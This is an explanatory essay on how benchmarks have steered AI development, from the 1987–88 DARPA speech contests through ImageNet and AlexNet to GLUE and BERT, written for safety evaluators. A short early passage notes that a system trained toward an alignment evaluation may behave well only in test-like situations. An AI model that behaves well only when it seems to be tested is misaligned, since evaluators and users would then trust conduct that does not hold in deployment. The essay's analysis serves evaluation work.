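# How benchmarks shape the AI systems that get built, and what this means for safety evaluators

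## What a benchmark is and how it can change what gets built

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers run benchmarks while they build a system and quote the scores when they release it. Regulators have begun to use them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help identify which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. A benchmark can affect the systems it measures, because developers know roughly what earns a high score and have reasons to want one.

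This matters to safety evaluators, who test AI systems for dangerous abilities or bad conduct. A test of autonomy, the ability to complete a task without human help or approval, may give early warning of a risk, but it may also give developers a goal. The size of that effect depends on the test and on what else is pushing developers in the same direction.

### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) breaks a benchmark into four components: a problem to solve, a standard dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by their scores. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The problem is to name the digit in each image. A model learns from the training images and then labels new images from the evaluation set, and the metric is the share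 it labels correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers call the benchmark saturated, meaning that its ranking no longer separates good methods from better ones.

In symbols, take a model $f$ and $n$ evaluation examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a right answer $y_i$. The model's average error on the test is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer is from the right one (for MNIST, 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one). Usually people care about a different quantity, the error to expect on new examples of the same kind. The average is a good estimate of it if the evaluation examples are independent of the model, if they are random draws from the same source as the new examples, and if there are enough of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka allow that weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice.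 But a claim such as "the field is getting better at recognising images" needs further assumptions, about how well these particular images stand in for others, and no score can supply those. Independence is the condition most at risk when developers build toward a test.

Safety evaluators run two kinds of tests. A capability evaluation tests what a system can do, such as finding a security flaw in software. An alignment evaluation tests how a system tends to behave, such as whether it lies to its user when a lie would help it finish a job. If developers successfully train a system toward a capability evaluation, it can do more, possibly including the thing that worried the evaluator. If they train it toward an alignment evaluation to improve its behavior, it may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the test.

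It also matters which part of a system developers change. The architecture is the structure of the model. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters across a whole image, while a transformer lets each piece of a text draw on the other pieces. The training method is how the model acquires its abilities, such as by predicting the next word in a large body of text, or by trial and reward on tasks with an automatic grader (reinforcement learning). Many recent systems are agents, which use tools and take many actions in sequence to reach a goal. An agent needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. A team can raise an agent's score by rewriting the scaffold without changing the model, so the claim that a benchmark changed AI is vague unless it specifies which part changed.

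### The speech recognition contests of 1987 and 1988

Researchers shared test data well before anyone held contests. In the early 1960s, Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, had 50 people write out letters and digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. According to *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), the pair tried another team's method on these cards and got 19.6% accuracy, compared with the 78.4% its inventors had reported.

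A funding crisis turned this occasional practice into an established one. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and the US government funded little work on it for most of the next decade and a half. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to fund the subject again without having to take researchers' word for their progress. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the solution to two DARPA programme managers, Allen Sears and Charles Wayne. DARPA would choose the task, competitors would transcribe recordings they had not seen before, and whoever got the most words right would win the grant. All competitors had to share their methods. This arrangement became known as the common task framework. The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), a neutral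 body, picked the test recordings and later supplied the scoring software.

Two teams took part in the first round, in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University brought a system that drew heavily on expert knowledge of speech. According to the team's account in DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of that March's workshop, more than 150 rules generated the possible pronunciations of each word, and the system also limited how long each sound could last (a "b" burst typically takes no more than 20 milliseconds). The contractor BBN brought a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states, roughly the successive parts of each sound. Each state has certain probabilities of producing particular acoustic measurements and of giving way to the next state. To recognise a sentence, the program searches for the words most likely to have produced the recording. *Combining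 Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989) explains that BBN's program estimated its probabilities from recorded speech and a list of the words spoken, without anyone having to mark by hand where each sound began.

According to Koch and Peterson, BBN's statistical system won narrowly in 1987 and decisively the next year, when DARPA invited five more teams. Theory-minded linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and the scores settled the matter after years of argument had failed to.

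Records from the time show that the teams were not tested under the same conditions in 1987. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* let each team use its own scoring software, and the teams were tested on different recordings. BBN reported on 100 sentences from four speakers whose voices its system had already trained on. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon reported on 100 sentences from ten speakers whose voices were new to its system, which is generally harder. According to Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Tests*, the organisers settled on one set of recordings for both kinds of system only in June 1988, though the sets had partly overlapped the previous October. The narrow win of 1987 is therefore weak evidence. The 1988 comparison is better evidence, but by then Carnegie Mellon was also reporting results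 for Sphinx, a statistical recogniser that its own speech group had developed alongside the rule-based one.

The shared test helped methods spread. Schwartz and colleagues were surprised to find that BBN's system worked best with a single pronunciation for each word, while some other DARPA teams allowed ten or more. On BBN's advice, Carnegie Mellon removed the alternative pronunciations from its Sphinx system, and performance "improved dramatically". Orr and Kang write that researchers who had complained that the contests were like being back in first grade began testing their own systems every hour, and some laboratories joined in without DARPA money.

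### Four routes from a test to a design

Benchmarks steer development most simply by affecting which work gets published and funded. DARPA openly used them to decide which work received grants. Koch and Peterson argue that a top score later replaced theoretical novelty as the requirement for acceptance at the main machine-learning venues, and that the safest career choice was to make small changes to the current top-scoring model. But an unusually large improvement in the top score can draw researchers to a different approach, as happened when the neural network AlexNet won an image recognition contest in 2012. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, complain that chasing top scores crowds out more promising work, such as collaboration between disciplines.

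Developers may also aim at the score itself. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. The team that won in 2009 did it by combining 104 algorithms. Orr and Kang recount that Netflix never deployed the result, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work and because the company had by then moved into streaming and cared more about what people watched than how they rated it. The prize changed what thousands of contestants built but had much less effect on Netflix's product. Companies still spend heavily on scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to do well on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

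Benchmarks influence systems more directly when developers reuse a test's tasks as training material. This worry dates back to the speech contests. Pallett warned in 1987 that trying out many variants of a system on the same recordings "constitutes training on test material", and noted that some of the grammars in use already fitted the finite list of sentences from which the test was drawn. The modern form is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Orr and Kang mention a dataset commonly used to train large language models that turned out to contain evaluation examples from the language test GLUE. Such leaks can be accidental, but developers also reuse test tasks deliberately and within the rules, for example by turning coding tasks into automatically graded exercises. The task designers' choices then directly shape what the model practises.

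Finally, benchmark scores over time form a trend line, which affects what people expect. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, argues that steady small improvements lead researchers to assume the pattern will continue, and that they replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one partly to keep it going. Chipmakers came to use Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as a schedule. An AI company or its investors could treat a trend in benchmark scores the same way and spend as much as needed to stay on it. This route is probably the hardest to document, since it works through expectations that people may never write down.

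### What counts as evidence of steering

The steering effect of a test is the difference between what developers build and what they would have built without it. Nobody can observe what they would have built, so every estimate of the effect involves some guesswork. The effect can also be limited to timing. If statistical speech recognition would have become dominant by the mid-1990s anyway, then DARPA's contests brought its adoption forward by a few years without changing which approach prevailed.

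Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If a change began before a test existed, the test didn't start it. The proceedings of the March 1987 workshop already include several papers on hidden Markov models from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, one of them described as an update on earlier work, so BBN was not alone in choosing statistics before the contests had shown which approach worked better. The contests therefore didn't start the statistical approach, though they may have persuaded others to adopt it.

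Insiders' accounts can help explain developers' motives, which a timeline doesn't show. A developer's statement is stronger evidence if it was made at the time and if the developer had nothing to gain by it. Koch and Peterson draw on 45 interviews, including one with John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system. Such interviews are valuable, but they took place decades after the events, and members of a winning team have some reason to remember the contest as decisive.

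Better evidence would come from an experiment that kept the developers, data and computing power the same, changed the test, and checked whether a different design scored best. Nobody did this for speech recognition. Koch and Peterson offer a suggestive comparison from later machine learning, where papers once commonly plotted accuracy against the number of training examples. Reviewers who expected such plots gave researchers a reason to build methods that could learn from little data. As tables showing only accuracy replaced these plots, researchers had less reason to do this, and methods no longer looked worse for needing enormous datasets.

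Other causes, such as customer demand and cheaper computing, could also explain what looks like a benchmark's influence. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, and Koch and Peterson attribute their poor reputation mainly to weak computers and a shortage of digital data to train them. Both problems were easing in the 1980s regardless of DARPA's contests, and DARPA wanted speech recognition for naval use whether or not it ranked systems. But the contests also came with a large new collection of recordings, about half of it meant for training. Systems that learned from data had more to gain from those recordings than systems built on expert rules. Some of the ranking's apparent influence may therefore have come from the data.

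A rising score does not by itself show that a benchmark influenced what was built. Suppose a company trains a larger model because its customers want a better chatbot. The model's scores will probably rise on dozens of tests, including some that nobody at the company has looked at. Eriksson and colleagues point to research showing that scores on AI safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, so a model could appear safer merely because it had become more capable. Contamination can also raise a score without any gain in skill.

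If a system scores much higher on a public benchmark than on a fresh test of the same skill, its developers have probably fitted something to the benchmark, intentionally or not. If the two scores are similar, the cause is harder to determine. Both scores will rise together if developers respond to the benchmark by building the real skill, but also if they ignore it and improve the skill for other reasons. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence beyond the scores about dates, motives and other possible causes.

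## ImageNet and the turn to large neural networks

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. For most of the 2010s it was the main test of whether a computer could recognise what a picture shows. Many researchers credit it with the turn to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, which is the basis of today's AI systems. The evidence is better than for the speech contests of the 1980s, because two researchers later retrained the leading ImageNet designs on a different set of images and checked whether the same ones performed best.

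### The dataset and the yearly contest

The builders of ImageNet wanted pictures for most of the nouns in English. They took the nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and typed them into image search engines. They then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to vote on whether each picture matched its noun. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection held 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. A separate group of people checked 80 of the categories and found that 99.7% of the labels were right.

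The contest began in 2010 and used 1,000 of these categories. Teams got about 1.2 million labelled images for training and another 50,000 for checking their work. They then submitted their programs' guesses for at least 100,000 new images, whose labels the organisers withheld. The organisers modelled their contest on another, PASCAL VOC, which had 20 categories and about 20,000 images in 2010. From 2012 the ImageNet categories included 120 breeds of dog, so a good score required telling similar breeds apart.

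Each image had one official label, even if it showed several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program has no way to know which of the two the labellers had in mind. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and accepted the answer if any of them matched. For $N$ test images, where image $i$ has the label $C_i$ and the program guesses $c_{i1}, \ldots, c_{i5}$,

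$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\, d(c_{ij}, C_i),$$

where $d$ is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they don't. Top-1 error counts only the program's most confident guess. The organisers also tried a measure that penalised near misses, such as confusing two breeds of dog, less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures put the teams in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

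The rule could still count a sensible answer as wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a picture of a dog on a street for which a program guesses two kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign. All five guesses are plausible, but the program gets no credit if the official label is something else. They cite an estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label.

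All of these measures are versions of accuracy. A team did not rank higher if its program needed less computing power, learned from fewer examples, or gave reasons that a person could follow.

### What AlexNet changed

The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 worked in stages, most of which people had designed by hand. The first stage measured local features of the image, such as the direction of the edges around a point. The next turned those measurements into a long list of numbers. Only the last stage, a support vector machine, learned from the labelled examples. It found a boundary that separated one category from the rest.

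In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network that learned everything from the pixels' raw colour values. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The Toronto team cut its error to 15.3% by adding training images from the wider ImageNet collection. The table gives the winning results that Russakovsky and colleagues report for teams that used only the official training data.

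| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs and partners | 28.2% | Hand-designed features, support vector machine |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | Hand-designed features, support vector machine |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | Convolutional network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Several convolutional networks, averaged |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | Deeper convolutional network |

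In 2012, the best program of the older kind did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, and three such programs finished within a percentage point of each other. This looks like a plateau, although the organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds since 2011, which may have made the task harder.

The Toronto network, which became known as AlexNet, followed an old design. Its first layer records how strongly each of its filters responds at each position in the image. The next layer applies its own filters to those responses, so later layers can respond to larger and more complicated shapes. The last layers turn the responses into a score for each category. During training, a procedure called backpropagation compares the scores with the right label. It then works back through the layers to find how much each of the network's parameters, or adjustable numbers, contributed to the error.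 It changes each parameter slightly and repeats the process on more images.

Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet as nearly identical in structure to LeNet, which Yann LeCun built in 1989, but much larger. By their count, LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) lists AlexNet's layers as five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 650,000 units in all. On the test images from the 2010 contest, the network had a top-1 error of 37.5% and a top-5 error of 17.0%.

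The network had about 50 parameters for every training image, so it could have memorised the images without learning anything that applied to new ones. The team reduced this risk with a new technique called dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that none can depend too much on particular others. Training such a large network also took a lot of arithmetic, so the team used graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed for video games and carry out many simple calculations at once.

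### How research changed after 2012

The contest drew 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. The University of Oxford's group had entered a program with hand-designed features in 2012 and got 27.0% error. In 2014 it entered networks with up to 19 layers and got 7.3%. These changes are fairly direct evidence that the 2012 result influenced participants' choice of methods.

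To see whether the wider field moved too, Koch and Peterson collected 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI conferences. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for words associated with five approaches to machine learning. They then used a statistical model to estimate how fast papers on each approach were appearing and when that rate changed. The rate for deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for the others stayed roughly flat. Because the field as a whole was growing exponentially, the other approaches' share of papers shrank. Koch and Peterson write that these methods "effectively faded away", which is a bit strong, since people kept publishing on them at about the old pace.

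Counts of papers can't show whether established researchers switched methods or newcomers arrived with new ones. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, between 2003 and 2012. For each later year, they measured how similar a person's new papers were to that person's earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Before 2013, this similarity had almost no relationship with how often the papers were cited. From 2013 on, papers that were 10 points more similar to their author's past work ranked slightly lower in citations, by about 2 percentile points. People who stuck with their old work also published slightly more papers. Researchers who had been successful before 2013 were slower to move away from their earlier work. These results are consistent with a shift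 in what the field rewarded, but they don't separate the influence of a benchmark from the appeal of a method that worked.

Koch and Peterson argue that the benchmark mattered because researchers ranked methods by accuracy alone. In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods were about equally accurate, so researchers could choose between them on other merits. Decision trees were easy to explain. Support vector machines came with a theory that favoured simple models, and another popular theory favoured methods that needed few examples and little computing. Large neural networks did badly by most of these standards, but they were the most accurate, and they kept improving as they grew. Other methods gained much less from extra data and computing.

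A principal scientist at Apple, who asked to remain anonymous, told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was "the path of least resistance", because it guaranteed at least some improvement on the benchmarks and a new idea did not. The companies with the most data and computers could take this approach furthest. According to Koch and Peterson, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent $20 billion or more on AI research in 2022, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion. In their account, the benchmark was one of several causes of the turn to large neural networks, alongside hardware and corporate money.

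A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes the relationship between benchmarks and deep learning as a symbiosis. Accuracy rankings favoured large networks. Because these networks were hard to interpret, reviewers found it harder to judge them in any other way, which made the rankings more important. If this is right, benchmarking and deep learning strengthened each other, and we can't say precisely how much each contributed to the change.

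The contest results also reflect better design, not just larger networks and datasets. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had extra layers that compressed the data passing through it, which let Google's team make the network deeper and wider without much more computing. Russakovsky and colleagues separated the effect of data from the effect of method on a related task, which was to find every object in a picture. The University of Amsterdam's 2013 program scored 22.6%, and 26.3% when trained on the larger 2014 set. The team's new method scored 32.0% when trained on the same set, so the new method added more than the new data did. Still, much of the design work of these years went into making deeper networks trainable, so new ideas and greater size often came together.

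### Training the same designs on different images

If ImageNet steered research, its particular contents may have affected which networks succeeded. For example, its many images of dogs may have favoured networks that recognise fur well. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) was an early check. It tested models on new images collected in the same way as the original test set. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking barely changed. However, all the models had been trained on ImageNet's training images, so the result provides little evidence about what would have happened with a different dataset.

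Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) went much further with *ImageNot*, a dataset the same size as the contest's, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, that they made as unlike ImageNet as they could. They started from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion captioned images from the web, and looked for WordNet nouns in the captions. They discarded nouns that ImageNet already used or that had too few images. For each remaining noun, they used a language model called RoBERTa to pick the images whose captions were closest in meaning to its dictionary definition. RoBERTa processes only text and was not trained on ImageNet, so it could not favour images that looked like ImageNet's.

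No person checked ImageNot's labels, and many are wrong. Its categories are an arbitrary mixture, including "cleats" and "batter". Salaudeen and Hardt trained a network to classify images as coming from ImageNot or ImageNet, and it was right 97% of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs on ImageNot from scratch. From most to least accurate on ImageNet, these were EfficientNet V2, ConvNeXt, the Vision Transformer, ResNet, Inception V3, DenseNet, MobileNet V3, VGG and AlexNet. Most are convolutional networks, but the Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Because Salaudeen and Hardt knew what order to expect, they could have kept adjusting the training settings until it appeared. To guard against this, they fixed the number of tuning runs for each design in advance and widened the search only if a design failed to train at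 all.

The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy was far lower on ImageNot, at about 40% for AlexNet and 60% for the best design, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. When Salaudeen and Hardt plotted each design's gain over AlexNet on one dataset against its gain on the other, the points fell close to a straight line, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

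This is strong evidence that the particular images mattered little. A contest with noisy labels, unrelated categories and no emphasis on dogs would have favoured the same designs, at least among these nine. Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that ImageNet's scale and diversity may be all that makes it special for comparing models.

The result doesn't show that the same designs would have been invented without ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that were already influential, most of them because they had done well on ImageNet. A design that somebody tried in 2014 and dropped because of a poor ImageNet score is missing from the comparison, even if it would have done well on other images. All nine designs are also neural networks, so the experiment didn't repeat the 2012 contest between AlexNet and the support vector machines. Given its ten-point lead in that contest, AlexNet would probably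 have won on ImageNot too, but that is a guess.

The experiment also kept the dataset's size and the scoring rule the same, so either could still have steered the choice of networks. The evidence on size is mixed. Salaudeen and Hardt point to earlier work in which rankings carried over less cleanly to small, old datasets such as Caltech-101, which researchers commonly used with only 15 to 30 training images per category. But in their own tests, they found much the same order on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training images in ten categories. A contest much smaller than ImageNet might therefore have favoured the same networks, provided it had plenty of examples in each category.

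For the scoring rule, MobileNet offers a hint. Its designers built it to run on phones and other small devices, and it came seventh out of nine on both datasets. A contest that charged teams for the computing their programs used would probably have ranked it much higher. Changing the pictures left the order alone, but changing what counts as good could easily have altered it. (MobileNet also shows that developers had reasons to build efficient networks even though the contest gave them no credit for it.)

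### Cheap parallel hardware

The main rival explanation is that deep learning took over because graphics chips (GPUs) became cheap and powerful enough to train large networks. Koch and Peterson themselves give this a lot of weight. Neural networks had fallen out of favour by the early 2000s, largely because they were hard to train. Backpropagation was slow on ordinary processors, which do one calculation after another, and building special chips cost too much. Training also often ended in a poor solution, so researchers had to repeat it many times. In 2009, the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng and his students published work showing that GPUs could make training much faster.

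The timing supports this explanation. Koch and Peterson note that researchers were using GPUs to train deeper networks before AlexNet. Krizhevsky had written fast neural network code for CIFAR-10 and got good results with it before he moved up to ImageNet. Neural networks were making similar progress on other image datasets and in language processing. The Toronto team would still have had the chips, the code and a reason to build larger networks if there had been no contest. But it's hard to see how anyone could have trained a network with 60 million parameters in time for the 2012 contest without GPUs.

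But hardware alone doesn't explain why neural networks won, because teams using other methods could buy the same chips. The University of Amsterdam's team trained a support vector machine on a GPU in 2011. The team won that year's contest for locating an object in a picture and came second at naming objects, with an error rate of 31.0%. GPUs mattered so much because extra computing could make neural networks more accurate, while it mostly didn't help the other methods.

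Large networks also needed labelled images. A set of more than a million was unprecedented in academic machine learning, because labelling had been too slow and expensive until ImageNet's builders used online workers. ImageNet therefore influenced research by supplying training data as well as by ranking results, much as DARPA's speech recordings had. ImageNot could not have replaced ImageNet in 2012, because the web collection it was built from didn't exist for another decade. The realistic alternatives were smaller datasets, on which a large network's advantage might have been less obvious.

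### A better method, found sooner

A more favourable reading is that ImageNet helped researchers notice a better method earlier than they otherwise would have. Moritz Hardt, who co-authored the ImageNot study, takes roughly this view in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." By the rules of statistics, researchers should have locked the test data away. They put it online and tested against it for years, which ought to have produced models that were good at the test and little else. But the rankings held up on new data, so the designs that won on ImageNet were better at recognising images in general.

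On this reading, ImageNet mostly affected when the field turned to large neural networks, and the evidence on accuracy fits that well. GPUs were improving and neural networks were advancing on other tasks, so somebody would probably have produced a similarly convincing result within a few years. Bao and colleagues note that most machine-learning researchers hadn't seen the shift coming and had regarded deep networks as computationally impractical. A public contest with a ten-point winning margin was a good way to change their minds quickly.

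Koch and Peterson could accept nearly all of this and still object to calling large networks "better", because the contest measured only accuracy. A hospital with a few hundred scans, or a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan, might have been better served if more researchers had kept working on methods that learn from little data or give reasons for their answers. The ImageNot experiment can't settle this disagreement, since Salaudeen and Hardt also ranked the designs by accuracy. Deep learning would probably have come to lead image recognition under almost any scoring rule that gave accuracy a lot of weight. A broader rule might have kept more people working on the alternatives, but nobody has measured how many, or what they would have found.

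## GLUE and the rise of general pretrained language models

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of nine tests of how well a program understands written English. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released it in April 2018. GLUE ranked programs by their average score across several tasks, whereas ImageNet ranked them mainly by how well they did one. GLUE's builders explained in advance what kind of model they hoped averaging would favour.

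### Nine tasks and one average

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh et al., 2018) consists of nine tasks drawn from existing datasets that language researchers already considered hard and interesting. Two tasks use single sentences. One tests whether a program can tell if a sentence is grammatical, and the other whether it can tell if a line from a film review is positive. The other seven use pairs of sentences and test skills such as recognizing whether two questions mean the same thing or whether one sentence follows from another.

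The tasks come with very different amounts of training data. MNLI, the largest, has 393,000 labelled pairs. RTE, which also asks whether one sentence follows from another, has 2,500, and a pronoun puzzle called WNLI has only 634. But all nine count equally. If $s_t$ is a system's score on task $t$ out of 100, its place on the leaderboard depends on

$$S = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{t=1}^{9} s_t.$$

Ten extra points on RTE therefore raise the total by 1.1, exactly as much as ten extra points on MNLI.

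The GLUE team wrote that they included tasks with little training data to "favor and encourage models that share general linguistic knowledge across tasks". Anyone could still train a separate model from scratch for each of the nine tasks, but the team expected the small datasets to make that approach uncompetitive. They allowed any architecture that could accept one or two sentences as input.

Their own experiments modestly supported this idea. Nine separate recurrent networks (which read a sentence word by word), one for each task, averaged 63.9. The best set of separate networks reached 66.5 using ELMo, an earlier pretrained model that supplies a description of each word in its context. A similar network that shared most of its parameters across all nine tasks reached 70.0. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the separate networks, because the team hadn't tuned them for each task.

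### How pretraining raised the average

Developers can share knowledge across tasks by training a model on all of them together or by pretraining it. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict words in a large body of ordinary text, which needs no labels. Developers then fine-tune a copy for each task by continuing to train it on that task's labelled examples. A network without pretraining has to learn both English and the task from RTE's 2,500 examples, while a pretrained network has already learned much of the English. One pretraining run also helps with all nine tasks, but a design specific to RTE can improve only a ninth of the score.

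OpenAI's first GPT model worked this way. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), trained a transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They adjusted its parameters to maximise

$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \ldots, u_{i-1}),$$

where $u_i$ is the next word or piece of a word and the model sees only the $k$ pieces before it. For each task they then added a small output layer and fine-tuned the whole model. To handle a pair of sentences, they joined the two with a separator.

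Google's BERT followed in October 2018. It was also a pretrained transformer, but it could use the words on both sides of each position. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built one version the same size as GPT, with 110 million parameters, and another with 340 million. The table gives some of their reported test scores. The averages leave out WNLI, on which GLUE's own baselines had done no better than always giving the most common answer.

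| System | Average | MNLI (393,000 examples) | CoLA, grammar (8,500) | RTE (2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system for each task | 74.0 | 80.6 | 35.0 | 61.7 |
| Recurrent network with ELMo | 71.0 | 76.4 | 36.0 | 56.8 |
| First GPT | 75.1 | 82.1 | 45.4 | 56.0 |
| BERT, same size as GPT | 79.6 | 84.6 | 52.1 | 66.4 |
| BERT, large | 82.1 | 86.7 | 60.5 | 70.1 |

The first row combines different systems, each the best at its own task. GPT beat this combination by only about one point on average and did worse on RTE. A BERT model of the same size scored 4.5 points higher than GPT, and nearly three quarters of that lead came from the four tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples. This is roughly the pattern GLUE's builders had planned for. But those four tasks accounted for only about a third of GPT's lead over the recurrent network, so pretraining did not automatically solve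 them. Radford and colleagues thought training on several tasks together would probably help with RTE, but they hadn't tried it.

### Why reading in both directions helped

In the sentence "The bank was steep," a left-to-right model processes "bank" before it has any sign that the word refers to a river. It can use "steep" when it processes later words, but it can't revise what it computed for "bank". The problem is worse when the task is to compare two sentences, because the model processes the whole first sentence before it reaches the second.

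A model that uses the text on both sides of a word can't simply be trained to predict the next word, because that word is already in its input. Devlin and colleagues instead picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of them, and trained BERT to predict the originals from the surrounding text.

BERT also had more training text than GPT, including all of English Wikipedia, so the scores in the table don't isolate the effect of reading direction. Devlin and colleagues ran a better comparison by training a left-to-right model and a two-way model of the same size on the same text. The two-way model got 86.5% on a small paraphrase task, compared with 77.5% for the left-to-right one. Its lead was 1.8 points on MNLI and only half a point on film reviews, which involve no comparison between sentences. The two models had to learn from different prediction exercises because they read in different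 directions. Otherwise, this is good evidence that two-way reading helped most on tasks that compare sentences, which made up most of GLUE.

The tasks also affected BERT's training more directly, because its developers changed the training to suit the kind of task they expected the model to be tested on. Devlin and colleagues added a second exercise, in which the model saw two passages and judged whether the second followed the first or came from somewhere else. They explained that important target tasks, such as question answering and deciding whether one sentence implies another, depend on how two sentences relate. Without this exercise, BERT scored 3.5 points lower on GLUE's question-answering task and half a point or less lower on the other three GLUE tasks they checked.

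It's much harder to credit GLUE with pretraining itself. Researchers had been pretraining language models and fine-tuning them since at least 2015, and GLUE's own baselines used ELMo. Radford and colleagues called GLUE "recently introduced" and tested GPT on several other datasets too. BERT also set records on SQuAD, a separate question-answering test where reading text in both directions helped even more. Pretraining would very likely have spread without GLUE, but GLUE made the gains easy to see in a single number and probably sped up the search for improvements on BERT.

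GLUE also became hard to avoid. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) looked at papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them reported results on GLUE.

### Would other tasks have favoured other models?

By July 2019 the best GLUE score was 88.4, above the benchmark builders' estimate of 87.1 for non-expert people. The builders had already released a harder successor, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019). Its eight equally weighted tasks include answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and choosing the likelier cause of an event. The team asked other researchers to propose tasks, received about 30 proposals, and dropped tasks that were too easy for a BERT-based system. They also preferred simple formats, so that researchers would have no reason to build complicated architectures for particular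 tasks.

Dehghani and colleagues used SuperGLUE to test how much the choice of tasks affects model rankings. They took the scores of 55 models, mostly variants of the transformer, and recalculated the average for every possible subset of the eight tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three. In a comparison of ten designs, the Switch Transformer ranked first overall, but the Universal Transformer, which ranked fifth, did best on the pronoun task.

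Salaudeen and Hardt found that neural networks kept their ranking when the photographs changed. Here the tasks changed as well as the data, and the winner often changed too. But many of the 55 models were closely related, and some of the tasks have only a few hundred test questions, so some of the changes in ranking may be noise. The weakest designs also stayed weak. Two convolutional designs in the smaller comparison did not make the top five in any of the task combinations that Dehghani and colleagues listed.

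That last result doesn't fit well with another of their arguments. Dehghani and colleagues point out that most GLUE tasks involve matching two pieces of text, which suits transformers because every word in one sentence can draw on every word in the other. They suggest that with different but equally sensible tasks, researchers might have put more work into pretrained convolutional networks. This is plausible, but re-ranking finished models can't test it, because SuperGLUE also relies heavily on comparing texts and nobody knows how good convolutional networks would have become with several more years of development.

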